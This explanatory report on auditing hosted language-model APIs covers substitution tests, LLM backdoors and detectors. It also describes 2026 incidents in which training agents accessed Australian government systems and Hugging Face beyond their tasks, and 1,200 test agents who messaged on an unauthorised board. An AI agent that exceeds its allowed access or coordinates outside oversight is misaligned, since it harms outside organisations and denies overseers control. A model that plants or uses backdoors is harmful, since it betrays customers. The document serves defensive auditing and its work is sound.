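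A host can try to avoid detection in ways other than keeping $\rho$ small. It can withhold the token probabilities that make testing easier, or recognise test requests and send them to the real model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) model this behaviour as a routing rule that can depend on the prompt and the customer's earlier requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) note in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that a seller can also train a cheap model to imitate the quirks auditors use to identify an expensive one. They add that a misconfigured gateway can have the same effect as deliberate substitution, so evidence of substitution alone does not establish fraud.

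### An audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied services it calls shadow APIs, which resell access to models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the official service isn't available, and don't disclose where their answers come from. The researchers began with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences and eventually found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. The operators of 15 services had no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time of writing.

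The researchers audited three popular services in depth. Each offered the same eight models, giving 24 *endpoints* (one model at one service). They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a chosen set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official service.

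| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek release | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering | 2 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | 2 |
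| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

Seven of the 11 mismatches are consistent with a seller cutting costs. In the other four, the closest match was larger or newer than the advertised model, so the substitution probably wouldn't have saved money. The tool may have confused closely related models, or the resellers may have sent requests to whatever model they could get.

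The GPT-5 result is also doubtful. On a hard mathematics contest, the two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model that small should have done far worse. The fingerprint may have correctly detected a difference from the official service but misidentified the replacement model.

False alarms alone can't explain 11 failures. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried LLMmap on six endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce about one failure. But the test was small, and three of its endpoints were set up to serve the advertised model, without the unusual settings a real reseller might use.

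The audit's most alarming result came from MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through all three resellers. Its fingerprint matched Gemini-2.5-flash at all three, so the drop isn't evidence of substitution. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have used the real model but sharply reduced how long it could think. In the insurer's threat model, that would be a hidden policy change. It would harm customers as much as substitution would, but accusing the resellers of swapping the model would be wrong.

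The researchers say that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it or establish what the seller intended. They don't extend the results to the 14 services they didn't audit. They also excluded documented channels such as Azure and routing platforms that disclose their routes, so the 45.83% figure can't be used to estimate how often a host like the insurer's substitutes models.

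### Model Equality Testing

Fingerprinting looks for the most similar model on a list. An auditor who has the claimed weights can instead test whether the host's answers could have come from them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this in four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In their main experiment, the model had to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia.
2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the host and ten from a trusted copy with the same settings.
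3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token, or the same character if the host returns plain text.
4. Check whether answers from the same source agree more often than answers from different sources.

The last step uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

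Here $k$ is the number of matching positions, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the host, and $z$ and $z'$ are two from the trusted copy. If both sources run the same model in the same way, all three averages are equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose two host answers match in 12 places on average, two trusted answers in eight, and a host answer and a trusted answer in seven. The result is $12 + 8 - 14 = 6$.

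To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers at random between the two groups and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect rounded weights and watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that some sellers add to text. It detected complete swaps more easily. Among 13 models, it caught every swap in every trial except those between members of the Llama family, where its power could fall to about 75%.

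Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with both a 32-bit and a 16-bit copy and flagged it only if it differed from both, so that a host could use either precision without failing. Eleven endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Those results are two years old and don't describe the same companies' endpoints today. They also don't show that 11 endpoints had swapped models. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, for example, but a lower temperature could also explain why their answers to any one prompt seemed less varied than the trusted copy's. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that the company knew nothing of the work before publication.

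The test has two practical weaknesses. A customer who sends the same 25 prompts ten times each is easy to recognise. The character count is also sensitive to trivial formatting differences. When Zhu and colleagues applied the test to a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, it raised an alarm in every trial. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and the alarm rate fell to 21% after the researchers put it back.

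### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The auditor sends the host 100 ordinary prompts, then has the trusted copy answer each one 100 times.

Each answer gets a score that is higher when its tokens are less likely under the trusted copy. At every point in the answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that actually came next.

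For prompt $i$, the auditor works out where the host's score $s_i$ falls among the trusted scores $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\Big).$$

The random number $U_i$, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If 93 of the 100 trusted answers have lower scores and none has the same score, $r_i$ is 0.93.

If the host runs the same model with the same settings, $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About ten of the 100 prompts should then give a value above 0.9. If 30 do, the host's answers are too often strange. The auditor measures the departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic. For 100 prompts, it is

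$$W = \frac{1}{1200} + \sum_{k=1}^{100}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{100}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest value, and $(k-0.5)/100$ is where it would lie if the spread were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models rounded to four bits, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for models rounded to eight bits. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would average 0.05 by chance. The insurer may not need to detect eight-bit rounding, because it changes the answers so little. It can check this by sorting its 200 old claims with its own eight-bit copy.

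The test had its highest average power, at least 0.86, when the researchers added a hidden system prompt that encouraged the model to break its safety rules. The test can detect both substitution and some hidden policy changes, so an alarm alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

Because the test needs only one answer per prompt, the insurer could use the host's answers to yesterday's claims instead of sending special test requests. It could pick 100 of them and generate the comparison answers on its own machine, so the host would have no test requests to recognise. The sorter would have to write out its reasons, since the name of a pile contains very little evidence. The insurer would also have to leave the temperature above zero, unlike in its daily probes, or the 100 comparison answers would be nearly identical.

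Zhu and colleagues didn't try the test against a host that knows exactly how it works. Such a host could use the real model for prompts where it expects the substitute's answer to look strange.

### Why honest hosts differ

Both tests compare the host with a trusted copy, but two honest hosts can run the same weights and still produce different text. They may use different temperatures, exclude improbable tokens, or penalize repetition. Some add their own system prompt, and their chips and software may handle the arithmetic differently. Hosts often don't document these choices.

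An auditor who compares a host with a single configuration may accuse an honest company of substitution. If the auditor raises the threshold until every honest configuration passes, the test may miss real substitution.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this trade-off in *API-TAIL*. They reason that an honest host's settings shift all of its answers together, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few very strange. Their test removes the shared shift and counts the strange answers that remain.

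The auditor sends 200 prompts and gets one answer to each. The trusted copy doesn't write anything during the audit. It reads each answer and calculates how surprising every token is. If $q_{t,T}(y_t)$ is the probability that the claimed model gives to the $t$-th token at temperature $T$, the *surprisal* of that token is $s_t(T) = -\log q_{t,T}(y_t)$. The standardised score of the whole answer is

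$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}},$$

where $H_t(T)$ is the surprisal the model would produce on average at that point, and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ is its variance. Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 50, when the claimed model's own writing would average 35 with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is 3.

Next comes the *temperature alignment*. The auditor doesn't know the host's real settings, so the test tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and picks the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

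$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{200} z_r(T)\right|.$$

At a higher temperature, the model is expected to choose unlikely words more often, so the same answers seem less surprising. If an honest host runs at a temperature of 1.0, the alignment will give a value near 1.0 and the scores will centre on zero. The alignment also absorbs part of the effect of penalties and system prompts, although these aren't changes of temperature.

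Finally, the test counts the answers that are still very surprising:

$$K = \#\{r : z_r(\hat{T}) > 3\}.$$

To set the threshold for this *tail count*, the researchers ran the claimed model themselves under 16 to 19 honest configurations. They found the 95th percentile of $K$ for each configuration and used the highest as the threshold, which was between five and eight answers out of 200. With a threshold of seven, the test flags the host if at least eight answers score above 3. At 10% substitution, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute.

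### How well API-TAIL works

Mei and colleagues tested two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. They tried several substitutes for each, which made 16 settings in all. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16. These are some of the results:

| Claimed model and answers | Substitute for 10% of requests | Power, 200 requests | Power, 400 requests |
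|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, from the same outside host | 0.33 | 0.62 |
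| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the test never caught the older release. Even when the researchers raised the substitution rate to 25%, the test's power was at most 0.07. The same release was much easier to detect when it came from the outside host, so how a host runs a substitute can matter as much as which substitute it uses. An older release is also a natural choice for a host that already has it installed.

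The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of the 26 endpoints the researchers classed as plain and honest. They classed ten others as special because each used roughly four-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. The test flagged one endpoint that had its own documented system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. With long answers, it flagged the four-bit Gemma endpoints in 2% to 53% of audits. An insurer that doesn't know whether its host is plain or special can't rely on the 6.9% figure.

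The result also depends on how many honest configurations the auditor considers. Qwen's developer penalizes repetition on its own platform. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of their list of honest configurations, the test flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits with short answers.

No host in the experiments was known to be cheating. The researchers made the substituted batches by mixing real answers from the cheaper models with answers they generated from the claimed one, at substitution rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. If a host replaced the model for every request, the whole batch would shift, and the temperature alignment might remove some of the evidence. The insurer could also run the rank-based test to cover that case.

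*API-TAIL* is a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, the company that designed the test and compared it with the two older ones. The company had to adapt both older tests to calibrate them for the same honest configurations. With 200 requests, neither then detected a 10% substitution by any of the main substitutes. Zhu and colleagues had earlier reported that their test usually beat Model Equality Testing, also under conditions they chose. An independent comparison would be more convincing than either of these.

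The insurer could easily afford the test. The 200 requests cost less than $0.16, and scoring the answers took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The insurer would spend more on a machine that can hold the claimed model and on someone who knows how to run it.

### When the weights are secret

The developers of closed models such as GPT-5 don't publish the weights, so outsiders can't run a trusted copy. But a customer who buys from a reseller can send the same prompts to the reseller and to the developer's official service.

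Model Equality Testing also works this way, because it needs only the text of the answers. *KBF* (2026) describes a cheaper method, which tests the model on facts at the edge of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers tried and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. But 16 comparisons is a small sample, and a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alarms in it.

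Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask each service for random digits or strings. Language models are poor at generating random output, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain numbers. A program learns these biases from known models and then flags any answer that would be very unusual for the official service, which the researchers call a *tell*.

If a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells and the official service almost never produces one, the number of requests needed is about

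$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\rho\, q},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of missing the substitution. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are tells and the reseller uses it for 10% of requests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one tell, the customer needs $3.0 / (0.1 \times 0.5) = 60$ requests. If the reseller halves $\rho$, the customer needs 120.

If the two models are too similar for any single answer to reveal the substitution, the customer can only look for a slight shift in the average. The number of requests needed then grows with $1/\rho^2$, so halving $\rho$ quadruples the number.

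In an experiment with 17 models and 80 requests per audit, the method had an average power of 0.85 against 30% substitution, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to tell apart. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models, which include the cheaper models from the same family that a reseller might well use.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin also compared companies that all offered the same open model. They could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in precision and low-level software. An auditor who used one company as the reference for another would therefore almost always find a difference, even if neither had substituted another model.

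The official service can change as well. If its performance drops temporarily while the customer is collecting reference answers, an honest reseller will look dishonest. The customer should alternate requests between the two services rather than rely on old reference answers.

A customer who buys directly from the developer has no service more official than that one to use as a reference, but can compare the developer's API with cloud platforms that sell the same model. Such a comparison might have helped during Anthropic's routing error of August 2025, because far more requests were misrouted on Anthropic's own service than on Google's. But if the developer made the same change everywhere, the customer could only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones.

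### Before accusing a host

Most alarms may be false even if the test is good. Suppose 2% of hosts substitute models, and a test catches 70% of those but also flags 7% of honest hosts. Out of 1,000 hosts, it will flag 14 of the 20 that cheat and about 69 of the 980 that don't, so only about one in six flagged hosts is cheating.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a four-stage check for services of unknown quality. The auditor sends at least 24 fingerprinting questions, runs Model Equality Testing, repeats a benchmark in at least three sessions to see whether scores or response times vary too much, and checks that a registered company runs the service. They advise avoiding any service that fails even one stage. This rule is sensible for a customer choosing where to buy, because wrongly rejecting an honest service does little harm. Failing one stage is not enough to justify an accusation,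 since each extra stage is another chance to flag an honest company.

Repeating the same test helps if the first alarm was due to chance, but not if the host uses a legitimate setting that the test fails to allow for, because that setting will trigger the alarm every time. The insurer therefore has to look for other explanations. It can begin by reading some of the answers, where a missing space or a cut-off sentence is easy to see. It should also run the whole procedure on its own copy of the model, treating the copy as a host, because if the test flags the copy, the problem is in the test.

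The insurer can then ask the host which temperature, penalties, system prompt and precision it uses, and test again with the same settings on its own machine. Before asking, the insurer should collect and save a second batch of answers, because a dishonest host might switch back to the right model once asked.

If the alarm persists, the insurer can try to identify the substitute. When the likely candidate is another open model, the insurer can download it and score the strange answers under both models. Answers that are very unlikely under the claimed model but ordinary under a smaller one are much stronger evidence of substitution than a difference from the claimed model alone. The insurer should also sort its 200 old claims again to see whether the difference has done any harm.

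Even then, the insurer should claim only what it has measured. It can write to the host that the answers don't match those of the published weights under any of the settings it tried, and attach the prompts, answers, dates and code. It can't tell from outside whether someone swapped the model deliberately, misconfigured a router or altered the weights. A passing result also has limits, because a close enough imitation would pass and the host could change models the next day. To establish which model produced a given answer, the insurer would need evidence from the host's own machines, such as attestation.

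## Tampered models and agents that exceed their instructions

In the tampering row of the insurer's threat model, an intruder alters the host's copy of the weights so that claims containing a certain phrase go straight to payment. The tests for substitution would probably miss this because they check for differences in ordinary answers, and the altered model answers normally unless the phrase appears.

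### How a hidden trigger works

Security researchers call such a change a *backdoor*, and the input that activates it a *trigger*. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small language model learns to name capital cities correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But some of its training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers "Lima" unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it answers "Quito". Its accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88%, so a test on ordinary questions doesn't reveal the backdoor.

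The trigger can also be something the user doesn't type, such as the system date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, whose training data contained pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data to an outsider. An operator who tested such an agent in 2025 might have found nothing wrong with it.

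An attacker can install a backdoor by *poisoning* the training data, which means adding bad examples to it, or by editing the weights directly. The insurer's intruder can replace the host's files, so they could use either method.

### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a customer could always find a backdoor by looking hard enough. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants advice on which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get their loans approved.

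Goldwasser and colleagues first consider a customer who can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a checker for digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The checker treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. They prove that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This works for any classifier, but they did not try to hide the checker from someone who reads the weights.

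The second result covers a customer who has all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to a narrow type of model. One version computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, and the model answers yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random numbers, and training changes only the $w_i$. The attacker trains the model normally but draws the $g_i$ from a rigged source that looks random. Adding a secret key to an input then shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and the decision flips. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the rigged model from one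 with truly random $g_i$.

The second result doesn't cover today's language models, which have many layers, nearly all of them adjusted during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call that result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also didn't show that any model in use contains an undetectable backdoor, or that a backdoor installed by poisoning would be undetectable. The first result is more relevant to the insurer because it applies to any classifier. An attacker who can add a signature checker to the sorter can plant a backdoor that the insurer can't find by sending claims and reading the answers.

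Later theory has come closer to proving that backdoors in current models can be undetectable, but hasn't proved it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that a backdoor in a network with many layers can be nearly undetectable even to a detector with unlimited computing power. But their proof requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and language models normally train their first layer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) offers a construction for modern trained networks, but its undetectability is only conjectured because the 2022 proofs don't directly apply to it.

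*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can train another model to recognise it too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With 10,000 triggers and a simple secret rule, the attacker's models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both did no better than guessing.

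This doesn't make detection easy, because the defender first needs examples of the trigger. The insurer would have examples only after discovering several false claims, which is a good reason to keep the full text of every claim it pays. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

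### What detectors can find

Most real attackers would probably use simpler methods than cryptography, and detectors have become fairly good at finding simple backdoors in small models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three observations. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Poisoned models tend to reproduce the examples used to poison them when prompted with the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. An approximate version of the trigger often works as well as the exact one. The scanner therefore extracts memorised text from the model, looks for suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

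According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is too few clean models to establish a low false-alarm rate. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner is less reliable when a trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code.

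Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with the same measurement for a few clean models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when Khilar played an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it, the method found neither of the two backdoors at any strength of evasion, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

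Detection can also be less reliable on larger models. Khilar cites research on detecting poisoned adapters, small sets of weights that people add to a model, by examining only their weights. The probability of ranking a poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a clean one fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance.

Both detectors need the model files, so only the host can run them on the copy in use. The insurer could scan the published weights it downloaded, but the intruder altered the host's copy.

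### The odds of finding a trigger at random

Without the files, the insurer could send random phrases and hope to find the trigger. Suppose the trigger is equally likely to be any of $2^{40}$ phrases, or about 1.1 trillion, which means that it has 40 bits of uncertainty. That is a short phrase. The vocabulary of Khilar's main model has 49,152 tokens, so a randomly chosen token has $\log_2 49{,}152 \approx 15.6$ bits, and 40 bits is less than three tokens. If each of $n$ probes contains one random phrase, the chance of finding the trigger is

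$$1 - (1 - 2^{-40})^n \approx \frac{n}{2^{40}}.$$

With a million probes, the chance of success is $10^6 / (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one in a million. At €1 per million tokens and 1,000 tokens per claim, they would cost €1,000. An even chance of success would require about 760 billion probes and cost €760 million.

The calculation assumes that only the exact phrase works. Microsoft found that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough. With only 49,152 possible tokens, about 150,000 probes would then give a 95% chance of success. A careful attacker can train the model to ignore near misses, so the insurer can't count on a single token working.

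A backdoor can show up in very few of a model's outputs. In an experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model with a known backdoor about Harry Potter wrote 512 random texts, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when the researchers compared the model with another one. Such a comparison can make a rare result easier to notice, but only after the result has been generated.

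Real claims are a better place to look for the trigger, because the intruder has to use it to profit from it. The insurer checks 100 of its 2,000 daily claims by hand, so each false claim has a 5% chance of being checked. At five false claims a day, the intruder submits 60 in 12 days, and the chance that staff check at least one is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. The results still take 30 days to arrive, and by then the fraud has cost €630,000. Even then, a false payment looks like any other sorting error unless someone compares the wrongly paid claims and notices the phrase they share.

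### Provenance and access records

The host can check for tampering without finding the trigger by comparing the hash of the file its servers load with a trusted hash of the developer's published weights. This would reveal even a backdoor that nobody could detect by studying the model. The undetectability theorems don't rule this out, because they concern a customer who has no honest copy of the file to compare against.

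The hash doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the published weights. The insurer then depends on *provenance*, the record of where a model came from, who trained it and on what data. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company could prove it had run the agreed training program on the agreed data and still have planted a backdoor through the random numbers used in training. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite a network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged, and Microsoft cites experiments by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor.

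Access records help against an intruder because they show who could change the model and when somebody did. Zhang and colleagues name three routes for poisoning a model already in use: the update channel, the environment where the model runs, and the registry from which servers fetch it. The insurer can ask its host for a list of who can write to each of these and a log of every replacement of the weights, with the hashes before and after. The host should keep a copy of the log that the people who can replace the weights can't edit. The insurer still has to trust what the host sends, unless it can get attestation.

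The insurer should ask for these records before it spends more on random tests. They cost much less than hundreds of billions of probes, and an intruder can't defeat them just by choosing a longer phrase.

It can also limit what a tampered sorter can do. If the payment system itself blocks immediate payments above €10,000, the limit applies whatever the model outputs. This wouldn't stop the intruder's €3,000 claims, but it would prevent immediate payment of much larger ones.

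### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Records are useful only if someone reads them. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing reached other organisations' systems, and the company found out days or weeks later.

| System reached | Act | OpenAI's discovery | Disclosure | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Services Australia | June 19, Australian time (June 18 UTC) | By August 12 | To the agency, September 10; to the public, September 24 | Internal training and evaluation |
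| Websites or data of three other Australian government bodies | June | Mid-August | Listed in OpenAI's public statement of September 28 | Internal training and evaluation |
| Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | July 11 to 13 | July 20 | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16; OpenAI published a technical report in August | Cybersecurity evaluation |

The Medicare dates come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails tabled in the Australian parliament. The list of agencies comes from OpenAI's statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage.

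The three other Australian cases varied in seriousness. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that agents used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

All these cases arose in training or tests. The model that entered the Medicare portal was an experimental one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The cases therefore don't indicate how often customers' deployed agents exceed their instructions. They are better evidence of how long such an act can go unnoticed.

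### Who read the records

OpenAI had given the Medicare agent an ordinary research task, to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble getting the figures and entered parts of the system that weren't public.

Services Australia took the portal offline 88 days later. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover what had happened and another 29 to email the agency. It wrote to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, so they read the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The agency took four more days to confirm the problem and close the portal. In the insurer's tampering row, an 88-day fault would cost €1.32 million.

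OpenAI had the relevant records from the start, but it began the review that uncovered the act only after the Hugging Face incident in July. The review covered what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In the July incident, Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Services Australia also had logs and a round-the-clock security centre. The published timeline includes no alarm in June, and staff were still searching the logs on September 18 to check OpenAI's account. The insurer's threat model has a column for who holds each signal. These delays suggest adding columns for who reads it, how often, and whom they must tell. OpenAI could help stop the agent if it detected the problem, but only Services Australia could close the portal.

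The first account of an incident may be wrong. In its email of September 10, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or keys. Later that month, it stated that the model had accessed credentials, among other things, as Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) also reports. A customer who received such an email should save its own logs immediately, before deciding that the incident was minor.

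### Concealment or poor review

These incidents may have had little to do with concealment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On this reading, OpenAI gave an experimental model too much access to the internet, monitored it too little, and was slow to tell anyone.

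Kwon has an obvious interest in that explanation, but the Medicare evidence mostly supports it. The agent was pursuing its assigned task, the company's records contained the act, and the public accounts mention no attempt to erase traces. OpenAI left the case out of the six incident reports it published on September 16, but this may have been routine. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the company's reporting framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", while the six reports came from faster tracks.

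The Hugging Face case is harder to explain by poor review alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The agents coordinated outside the rules of the test, but this doesn't establish that they were trying to hide from OpenAI, and METR was still able to read the messages.

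Searching old logs also creates a selection effect, because it finds only acts that left traces in them. The incidents that OpenAI found this way therefore can't show that concealment is rare. OpenAI is now reviewing agent tests back to November 2025, and that review will also miss acts that left no traces.

If poor review explains the failure, an operator can fix it cheaply by assigning someone to read the logs and raise an alarm when an agent contacts an unapproved system or keeps trying after a refusal. If the insurer ever lets its sorter call tools, it should also guard against concealment by having the gateway that carries those calls write the log and by denying the agent permission to change it.

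## Verifying which model and settings produced an answer

So far, the insurer has had to judge its host by the answers it receives or by records the host chooses to send. With evidence about the computation itself, the insurer could determine whether the approved model produced the answer for a single claim.

### Why 29 checks can be enough

Suppose the host uses a cheaper model for 10% of requests, and the insurer can check any request conclusively. Each random check has a 90% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance that $n$ checks find at least one substituted answer is

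$$1 - 0.9^n.$$

If the host substitutes 10% of requests, the insurer has a 94.8% chance of catching it with 28 checks and a 95.3% chance with 29. If the insurer checks 29 of its 2,000 claims every day, the chance rises to 99.8% by the end of the second day. If the host substitutes only 1% of requests, the insurer needs 299 checks for a 95% chance of catching it.

Statistical tests of the text need more requests than conclusive checks do, because no single answer can prove which model produced it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when a host used an 8-bit copy of the model to answer 20% of requests. If each check could show conclusively whether the copy had produced an answer, 29 checks would detect that host 99.8% of the time.

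The calculation assumes that the host doesn't know, when it answers, which requests the insurer will check. The insurer should therefore choose them after the answers arrive, and treat missing evidence as a failed check. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, 29 checks have a 25% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If all 29 checks are clean, they rule out only substitution rates of about 10% or more.

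### Content hashes

Replicate, a model-hosting service, identifies each version of a model by a hash of that version's contents. With almost no effort, a customer can record the hash when testing a model and use it to keep calling the same version later.

The hash alone doesn't prove which model Replicate is running, because the customer never receives the file that Replicate's servers loaded. The customer has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. *Silent Updates* therefore claims too much when it says that a customer who records the hash can later verify that the model in use is bit-identical to the one it tested.

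A content hash protects the insurer from unannounced upgrades by an honest host, but not from a host that lies. The host can also change filters or routing that the hash doesn't cover, as it can with a pinned version name.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

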